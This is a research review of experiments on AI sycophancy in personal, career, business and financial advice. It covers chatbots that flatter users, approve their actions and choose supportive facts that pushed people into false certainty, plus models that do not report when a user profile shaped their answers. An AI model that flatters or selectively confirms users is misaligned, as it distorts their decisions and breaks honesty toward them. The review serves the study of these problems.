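Flattery in career advice takes a different form, because people often ask about something they have made or already half decided to do. Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance gives some idea of how Claude responds. Its automated grader counted answers as sycophantic if, for example, they told someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

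These figures limit how high the rate can be for the practical subjects. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total, so they account for 3 of the 9 percentage points. Health, careers and personal finance together made up 64% of conversations. Even if they accounted for all of the remaining 6 points, their average rate would be only about 9%. The true average is probably lower, because spirituality accounts for some of those points.

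Here too, sycophancy was more common when users pushed back. The grader found it in 18% of those conversations and 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations, which may partly explain the higher rate of sycophancy there. After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 to give franker relationship advice, it was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on that subject and also improved in other fields, though other parts of its training had changed too.

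In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wanted Claude to praise their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge. A single conversation can't show how much a model's assessment depends on whose work it is. Researchers could measure this by submitting the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the responses. They could also test career advice by describing the same job offer once as one the user wants to accept and once as one they hope to refuse.

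The 9% figure also comes from a version of Claude grading Claude conversations, and it could be too low if the grader misses the same problems as the Claude it is grading. The grader saw only what people wrote, so the data would not show whether a user who resigned on Claude's advice regretted it six months later. According to ThePrint, Claude acknowledged its limitations in 47% of the conversations.

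### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a randomised trial that measured how AI advice affected the people who received it. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023 and gave a random half access to an adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could ask for more detail on any of them. The other half received links to free business guides, which they seem to have barely used.

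On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But it reduced performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses performed below the median before the trial. Owners above the median may have gained more than 15%. After correction for testing several effects, the loss is fairly well supported (p = 0.02), while the gain could more easily be chance (p = 0.09).

Struggling and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

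A published conversation shows how reasonable-sounding advice can lose money. A milk seller in the weaker group had raised prices after the supplier did, and customers were leaving. The adviser sensibly suggested explaining the increase to them, but it also proposed a free litre for anyone who bought ten, without asking about the seller's margin. Suppose milk costs the seller 50 shillings a litre and sells for 60. Ten litres bring a profit of 100 shillings and the free litre costs 50, so the offer halves the profit on each ten-litre sale. The seller would gain only if the offer brought in many more sales.

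Differences in owners' ability to judge the adviser's suggestions explain the split better than flattery does, since strong and weak owners got similar suggestions. The split appeared even though the researchers had warned the Kenyan owners that the adviser could be wrong and told them to think carefully about what to adopt. Schoar and Sun similarly found that a video recommending stock-picking more easily swayed people who knew less about finance.

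Still, a menu of suggestions resembles a pleasing answer in that the owner can pick whatever appeals and the adviser doesn't have to say that an idea is bad. The researchers had instructed the adviser to answer this way, so the format didn't come from training on approval. They also compared it with business guides, not with a blunter adviser, so the trial didn't test whether more candour would have protected the weaker owners. GPT-4 has also long been out of date. A newer model might ask about margins first, but the owner would still need judgement to choose among its suggestions.

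### How soon a mistake shows

Mistakes in medical and career advice come to light at very different speeds. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements:

| Mistaken advice | When the harm usually shows | Can the user trace it to the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home with a medical emergency | Hours or days | Usually, but those worst affected may never leave a rating |
| Have an unnecessary scan | Often never | Rarely, because a normal result feels like a success |
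| Keep seeking reassurance about a fear | Weeks or months | Rarely, because each answer brings relief |
| Ask for too little pay | Often never | Rarely, because nobody learns what a bolder request would have won |
| Cut prices | Weeks or months | Sometimes, if the owner keeps good accounts |
| Leave a secure job | Months or years | Rarely, because nobody sees how the old job would have turned out |

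In health care, patients' later ratings would reveal false reassurance more easily than false alarms. A patient who nearly died after following advice to stay at home knows that the advice was wrong, but someone who spent a night in hospital over indigestion may be grateful to have been taken seriously. Training on these ratings could therefore make a model too cautious, unless doctors also judged whether the visit had been necessary.

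Career mistakes are hard to detect even when measured in money. The Kenyan businesses in the control group averaged about 7,000 shillings in weekly profit, so a 10% drop would be 700 shillings a week, which an owner could easily put down to slow trade. The researchers could detect the harm only because they had hundreds of owners and a control group. In salaried careers, the results of a decision take even longer to appear and a person changes jobs only a few times, so a trial of AI advice on resigning would need many people and several years.

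## Experiments on what people decide after agreeable AI advice

To test whether an agreeable adviser leads people to worse decisions than a franker one, researchers have to vary how agreeable the adviser is and record what people then decide. Two experiments from 2026 did this, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, an agreeable chatbot left people surer they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. In the other, people who consulted a chatbot that favoured their first inclination moved away from that inclination and made fewer mistakes.

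### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approve of something the user has done or plans to do. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly in popular Reddit replies. According to the abstract, the models approved "49% more often than humans", but the gap is in percentage points. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, people approved in 39% of the answers that took a clear position and the models in 87% on average, which is more than twice as often.

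Most answers took no clear position. Across all answers, including those, people approved of the user's action in 12% and disapproved in 19%, while GPT-4o approved in 19% and disapproved in 2%. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7%. Much of the gap between people and models therefore comes from how rarely the models disapproved. Popular replies on Reddit may also be blunter than a friend's advice. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

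Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings after agreeable advice differed from ratings after disapproving advice:

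| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. The reply's verdict mattered more than its tone, since a warm, chatty tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People rated the agreeable advice 9–15% higher for quality, trusted its source 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

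According to the preprint, however, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared an adviser that always approved with one that always disapproved, and can't show whether the first made people more stubborn or the second made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also sought real quarrels in which either side might have a case, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right.

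A later study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including two researchers from Cheng's team, did use a neutral chatbot (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026). In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict once with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. The agreeable one did not lead them to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from feeling right or wanting to make amends, but the result suggests that disapproval produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

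### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, working out a tax bill or giving to a stranger. In most tasks, participants' pay depended on what they chose. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or spent about three minutes with a chatbot, starting from a prewritten message that described the task and their leaning.

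Sixty-two percent of the arguments the standard chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. If people had simply accepted this advice, those leaning in opposite directions would have ended up further apart, but their choices moved closer together. Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations. With one, each group moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other, narrowing the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in most of those the change could have been due to chance.

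Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement, because the inclination may have been right. The improvement of 0.12 standard deviations on the seven tasks with a correct answer is better evidence that the advice helped. It would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That effect is small, but it goes against the prediction that sycophantic advice makes decisions worse.

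A second version of the chatbot was also instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Of its arguments, 77% supported their leaning, and the gap between the groups narrowed by only 0.03, which could be chance. So the extra sycophancy cancelled nearly all of the movement away from first inclinations, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been on their own. This version also reduced errors less than the standard one, though the difference was not always statistically clear, and it raised people's confidence in their choices more. That is a bad combination for someone like the saver, who needs to know how uncertain a recovery is.

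Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of whether people stayed near their first inclination, and flattery was the weakest. A chatbot can apparently flatter users and still help them if it mentions a drawback they had missed. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, a team at MIT is now testing separately the effects of how far a model shifts its answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters the user.

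Few researchers expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also expected it to push people further apart. Only 10% expected it to bring them together by as much as it did. Just six predicted that the chatbot would narrow the gap even though its sycophancy tended to widen it.

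### True examples, badly chosen

If the choice of arguments matters most, an adviser can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this by showing 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asking them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were, and a chatbot using GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

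| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A participant who suspected "going up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the true rule, and so gives no evidence for one over the other. Random sequences ruled out that guess at once. Most people who saw them still didn't find the rule, but they knew they hadn't. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no more harm than the chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

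More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, perhaps because the game was harder for them. Even if every dropout had stayed and failed, about 25% of that group would have found the rule, around four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. The game was abstract, though, and participants earned $1.10 whether or not they solved it.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why careful reasoning doesn't protect people. Suppose a saver thinks it equally likely that shares like hers usually recover (60% of past cases were recoveries) or usually don't (40% were). She mentions one of these views to a chatbot, which picks a past case as though that view were true. Hearing of a recovery raises her belief that such shares usually recover from 50% to 60%, and hearing of a failure lowers it to 40%.

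If a saver mentioned the hopeful view, she hears of a recovery 60% of the time, and her belief in that view afterwards averages 52%. If she mentioned the gloomy view, her belief in the hopeful one averages 48%. The average across many savers is still 50%, so they have learned nothing about shares from the cases, but each has tended to drift towards the view she mentioned. If the chatbot keeps choosing cases to match her first remark, she will eventually be almost certain that the remark was right.

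In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated longer conversations, including some in which the chatbot could report only true facts. In each of 100 rounds, a perfectly logical user voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one she believes more strongly. The chatbot then reports one of two new facts.

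Suppose the saver's shares will not recover, and each fact has a 60% chance of being discouraging. An impartial chatbot would give her an encouraging fact 40% of the time. If she has just sounded hopeful, and the chatbot responds by reporting an encouraging fact whenever either of its two facts is encouraging, she would get one 64% of the time, because both are discouraging only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Each encouraging fact also makes her more likely to sound hopeful in the next round.

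Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that always chose the most agreeable reply and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty rarer but didn't prevent it. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic didn't prevent it either, and selective truths were harder for that user to detect than invented facts.

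The simulated user learns only from the chatbot and can't consult friends, newspapers or bank statements. The model therefore shows that selective agreement is enough to mislead a rational person, but it doesn't predict how many real people would be misled.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' findings are more alike than their headlines. Conlon and Schwardmann tested two chatbots that differed only in how sycophantic their instructions were, and the more sycophantic one left people closer to their first inclination. Cheng and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The studies disagree about whether agreeable advice is worse than none, and of the two, only Conlon and Schwardmann's included people who decided without a chatbot.

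Each comparison answers a different practical question. Someone who would otherwise decide alone needs to know whether the chatbot's advice is better than none. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which leads to better decisions, even if both are better than no advice. The number game is relevant to the developer's choice because it shows how much worse people do when an adviser picks examples to suit them instead of picking impartially.

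Political opinions fit this pattern too. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Batista and Griffiths summarise the study as showing that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study. Only chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them.

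The subject of the advice probably matters as well. A chatbot can give someone with a tax bill facts they lack, but when someone describes a quarrel, it gets only one side and has few facts to add, so less offsets the effect of agreeing. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, which counts against this explanation. But their moral tasks, such as giving to a stranger, didn't involve accusations of bad behavior. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved.

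Conlon and Schwardmann mostly studied choices that affected participants' pay, while Cheng and colleagues asked participants what they intended to do. It is easy to say one will apologise, and nobody checked whether the participants did. Paid choices are more convincing evidence, although typically only a few dollars were at stake.

The saver's question partly resembles both experiments. A chatbot can give her useful information about single companies and short time limits, as it could about the tax bill. But she chose the shares herself, and selling them at a loss means admitting a mistake, as apologising does. The portfolio task in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment involved no past decision to defend, because it used money the researchers had just given participants.

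### Three weeks of agreement

Studies of single conversations can't show whether small effects add up, so Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to use an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

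People who used the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) but spent as much time with them.

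The agreeable chatbot did not make people more certain of their views, or less humble about what they knew, than the neutral one did. This is mildly reassuring about the spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, but it is a weak test of them. Participants could choose a different topic each time, and the chatbot started afresh in every session, so a single false belief had little chance to build up. It would have far more chance to do so in someone who asks about the same falling share every night.

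Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were more inclined to act on uncritical advice about a doubtful plan. This is the closest the study comes to showing worse decisions, but its results don't establish whether people who acted on the advice were worse off. In a separate experiment, they found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people feel they had already talked a problem through enough, and expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort. Both effects were small, but if they discourage people from seeking a second opinion, those people lose the most obvious protection against bad advice.

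### How much agreement users want

If people always preferred more agreement, companies competing for users would have a reason to keep supplying it. Cheng and colleagues' ratings are poor evidence of such a preference, because almost anyone would prefer a supportive adviser to one that condemns whatever they have done. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation drove participants' enjoyment in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but the same caution applies, because people can enjoy some validation without always wanting more.

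Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower than the standard one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. That choice had real consequences for a few of them. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by about 5 percentage points, so participants cared more about having a better model than about how flattering it was.

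Participants also tended to ask for a chatbot's help where it was likely to be useful. They wanted help more with complicated tasks and those with a correct answer, and less with moral ones. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclinations than others did, which suggests that regular users aren't especially easy to lead.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as users like best. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because they compared only two levels of validation. If approval falls equally fast on either side of a peak, users' preference for 62% supporting arguments over 77% means that the peak is below about 70%. It could be at 62% or well under it. They would have needed to test a version less sycophantic than the standard one to locate the peak.

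Ibrahim and colleagues partly filled this gap by having 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the agreeable chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but the researchers also removed any remaining validation from the neutral one's answers, which probably made it less supportive than an ordinary assistant. Together, the two studies suggest that people want some validation but no more than they already get, which is roughly what Conlon and Schwardmann propose. However, this study covered personal problems and the other covered mostly economic choices, and people may prefer different levels of validation for each.

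People who picked the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that its advice was the most objective. Many users may therefore value being understood more than being told they are right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that an assistant can be supportive while criticising a plan, so a developer could try to build one that shows users it understands them without simply agreeing with them.

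Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that companies are making their models steadily more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version of the model in their experiment. Average one-sidedness rose so slowly from 2024 onwards that the change could be due to chance. Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to reach that version's level. The test covered only first replies, so it would miss models that give way when users argue. It could also miss a brief rise in sycophancy, such as the one that followed the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

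Even if models already give users the amount of validation they like best, that amount may not be best for their decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, each extra percentage point in the share of arguments supporting a person's leaning was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less movement away from it. If that relationship held down to an even split of arguments, a balanced chatbot would narrow the gap between opposing groups by about 0.35 instead of 0.22. Some of that extra movement would presumably correct mistakes. But a company that tunes its models to users' preferences would have no reason to supply a more balanced version, since its users are content with the one they have.

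## Trials of disclosure and warnings

A company that doesn't want to make its assistant less agreeable could instead tell users that the assistant tends to take their side, and leave them to correct for the bias. Regulators have long relied on similar disclosure by human advisers who earn commissions. Disclosure protects clients only if they know how far to correct for the bias, and if disclosing it doesn't make the advice worse. Experiments with human advisers have found that both conditions can fail.

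### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. Students playing clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer estimates. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the client was accurate, and others when the client guessed too high. In one group, clients saw a note in large type under the suggestion, which stated that the adviser's pay rose with the client's estimate.

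That experiment had 147 participants. Cain's dissertation of the same title also describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
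|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Jars: client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Jars: client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: client's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: client's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In the house experiment, disclosing the conflict of interest led advisers to raise their suggestions by a further $19,000. Clients who knew of the conflict went about $25,600 below the advice, compared with $11,200 for those who didn't, but this extra correction was too small to offset the advisers' increase. The rise in clients' average estimate could be due to chance, but the fall in their earnings, by more than a third, probably isn't.

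The jar estimates are weaker evidence because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often pushed clients towards the truth. After disclosure, clients' average estimate was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, though individual guesses were further out.

Cain suggests that the advisers exaggerated more to make up for the discounting they expected from clients, and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Clients corrected too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once heard. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that it came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction did not significantly reduce its effect on their answers.

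A chatbot has no guilt to relieve, and it can't exaggerate to overcome a warning it never receives, such as a banner shown only to the user. Training could still have a similar effect. If a developer trained a model on ratings from users who had seen a warning, the answers that won approval despite the warning would score best. But the part of the problem that comes from clients applies more directly to AI.

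### Following advice one distrusts

Disclosure can also make it harder to refuse. In six experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, people chose between two lotteries, one of which had plainly better prizes. In most of them, the adviser would win something only if the chooser took the worse lottery. The table shows how many did so in the four experiments that compared disclosure with silence:

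| | Adviser silent | Adviser disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, adviser watching | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes, adviser watching | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knew more about the prizes | 55% | 82% |
| Chooser decided in private | 12% | 42% |
| Chooser decided in front of the adviser, then reconsidered in private | 21% | 41% |

Choosers trusted the advice less after a disclosure such as "I get a prize if you pick B", but they felt more pressure to follow it because the disclosure also worked as a request for a favour. A later paper, *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), adds a second source of pressure. After a disclosure, people worry that refusing the advice may look like calling the adviser dishonest, even when the conflict of interest isn't financial.

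Disclosure did less harm when choosers had some distance from the adviser. When the experimenters disclosed the conflict, 53% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it. In the last row of the table, 71% of those who heard a disclosure had picked the worse lottery before they got the chance to reconsider. But even people who decided entirely in private did worse with a disclosure than without one, and none of the experiments showed disclosure leaving people better off than silence.

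AI users normally decide in private, and the chatbot receives no prize if they agree. Most of this pressure should therefore disappear, which makes AI a fairly favourable setting for disclosure.

### Where disclosure has helped

The better results for human advisers mostly come from disclosure that changed the adviser's behaviour. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews several laws that require doctors' payments from drug companies to be public. One in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The fall in generic prescriptions is odd if the law worked only by reducing doctors' preference for branded drugs. The overall fall also doesn't show that patients were healthier.

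Other laws had mixed effects. A 2012 federal law barely changed the average payment, but companies then paid larger amounts to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because clients could punish a bad adviser, or because the same adviser and client met repeatedly and reputation mattered. But disclosure still hurt clients in Cain's house experiment, which kept pairs together for four rounds, so repetition alone isn't enough. Easy access to a second opinion should also help, since clients can then favour an adviser with no conflict of interest. Deck and Tracy found that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers already compete for clients.

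Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable laboratory results often depend on making it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, we can learn little from those results about a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment, and even less about a chatbot. Disclosure can even raise trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, though less so when they stopped to think about it.

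### Warnings above the chat

The most direct test with AI is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In it, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

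The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything. The table shows what the other two did, in standard deviations, compared with no label:

| | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How right the user felt | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
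| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The warnings changed what people said about the chatbot without clearly changing what they thought of their own behaviour, but the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The effect on how right people felt was almost as large as the effect on how objective the chatbot seemed, though only the second was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.15 as too small to matter, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt, so the warnings may have helped slightly. Even 0.2 would be a modest effect for a permanent banner, and the study again measured what people intended to do, without checking who apologised.

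Neither warning made people feel less understood by the chatbot, which may be why it still influenced them. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that users accept that flattery sways other people but doubt that it sways them. They cite a similar result by Marvel and Ju, in which labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. The fall in willingness to return gives companies a commercial reason to keep their warnings mild.

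### Teaching users to ask for criticism

Users can also try to get less sycophantic answers. According to *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. The saver with the falling shares could ask for the case for and against selling without saying that she thinks she should hold.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether people make better decisions after learning to prompt chatbots in ways meant to reduce sycophancy. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by importance for survival in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for clear prompts, while the other learned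 to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

After this training, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's mistaken item at the same rank the user had given it, with odds about a quarter of those in the other group. But it included mistaken items in its advice as often as before, and the trained group's final rankings were no more accurate. By one measure, GPT-4o had mirrored the trained group more closely at the start, so part of the improvement could be a return to normal. With only 60 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show what a warning alone achieves, because both groups received one.

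Users in this task had to show the model a ranking before discussing it, which limited how much they could withhold. The saver can withhold more, but she may gain little from putting the same leading question to a second chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their standard chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning, was about as sycophantic as other leading models. For a useful second opinion, she would need to ask a neutral question or consult a person who knows her finances.

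### Whether users notice by themselves

Warnings would matter less if people could spot sycophancy on their own. They can recognize it when it is blatant and someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. In everyday use, sycophancy is usually milder and no one asks users about it.

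Under those conditions people do much worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people solved problems with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and half noticed no difference. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that participants greatly underestimated how far a chatbot had moved towards their opinions. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to reflect on their conversations, 7% of those with the agreeable chatbot and 8% of those with the disapproving one described their chatbot as objective or unbiased.

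People seem to recognise sycophancy by its tone. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Participants became suspicious when the chatbot both complimented them and changed its position to match theirs. When it changed its position in a neutral tone, many found it more authentic. A developer who responded to complaints by removing the compliments could therefore leave the more serious problem, the chatbot adopting users' views, and make it harder to notice.

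*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* shows that users' impressions reveal little about an AI's accuracy. The study gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. In separate studies, people discussed policy questions or worked on emails with only one of these versions, so they had nothing to compare it with. They rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about equally for respect, trust and satisfaction, and the accurate one lower for respect and satisfaction.

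Some users test chatbots for sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. People described submitting business ideas they knew to be bad, asking the same question with a different slant, checking other sources and pretending to be someone else. These tests are sensible, but people who post about sycophancy are unusually alert to it, and the first test works only if the user already knows the idea is bad.

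Suspicion doesn't always protect people either. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who became caught up in delusions during long chatbot conversations. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was humouring them but carried on.

### What a company could disclose

A broker can disclose a commission in one sentence that includes who pays, how much and for which fund. From this, the client can also tell which way to correct for the bias. Even a bias that involves no payment can be easy to describe, as when a surgeon admits that surgeons tend to favour surgery. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied this kind of disclosure in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*.

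Sycophancy has no payer to disclose and no fixed direction. It pushes one saver towards holding an investment and another towards selling, depending on what each has said. The amount also varies by topic, and Claude, for instance, was sycophantic far more often about relationships than in guidance conversations overall. The provider may not know that a new version is more sycophantic, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

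A general warning avoids these difficulties because it is not specific. It is easy to add and always true, but it appears above good answers as well as bad ones. Someone whose retirement fund has fallen, and whose assistant rightly tells her to do nothing, would see the same warning as the saver who needs her deposit in eighteen months. If the warning worked, it might frighten the retirement investor into selling.

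A published sycophancy score would help people choose between assistants but not judge a particular answer, and it would depend heavily on the test. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the most sycophantic version scored 18 percentage points worse than the ordinary one on a test of whether it agreed with users' opinions, and 51 points worse on a test of whether it kept to the truth under pressure. A score might do more good by embarrassing developers than by informing users, much as the payment laws influenced doctors and drug companies. But developers could also respond as the drug companies did, by improving little beyond what the score measures.

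Sun and Wang propose that the assistant should signal when it adapts an answer to the user. Unlike a banner, this would show the user how much the answer had changed and in which direction. But models' reports of their own adaptation are unreliable. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with a memory tool, answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardly ever mentioned that a user profile had influenced them. A more dependable method would be to run the question again without the user's opinion and compare the two recommendations.

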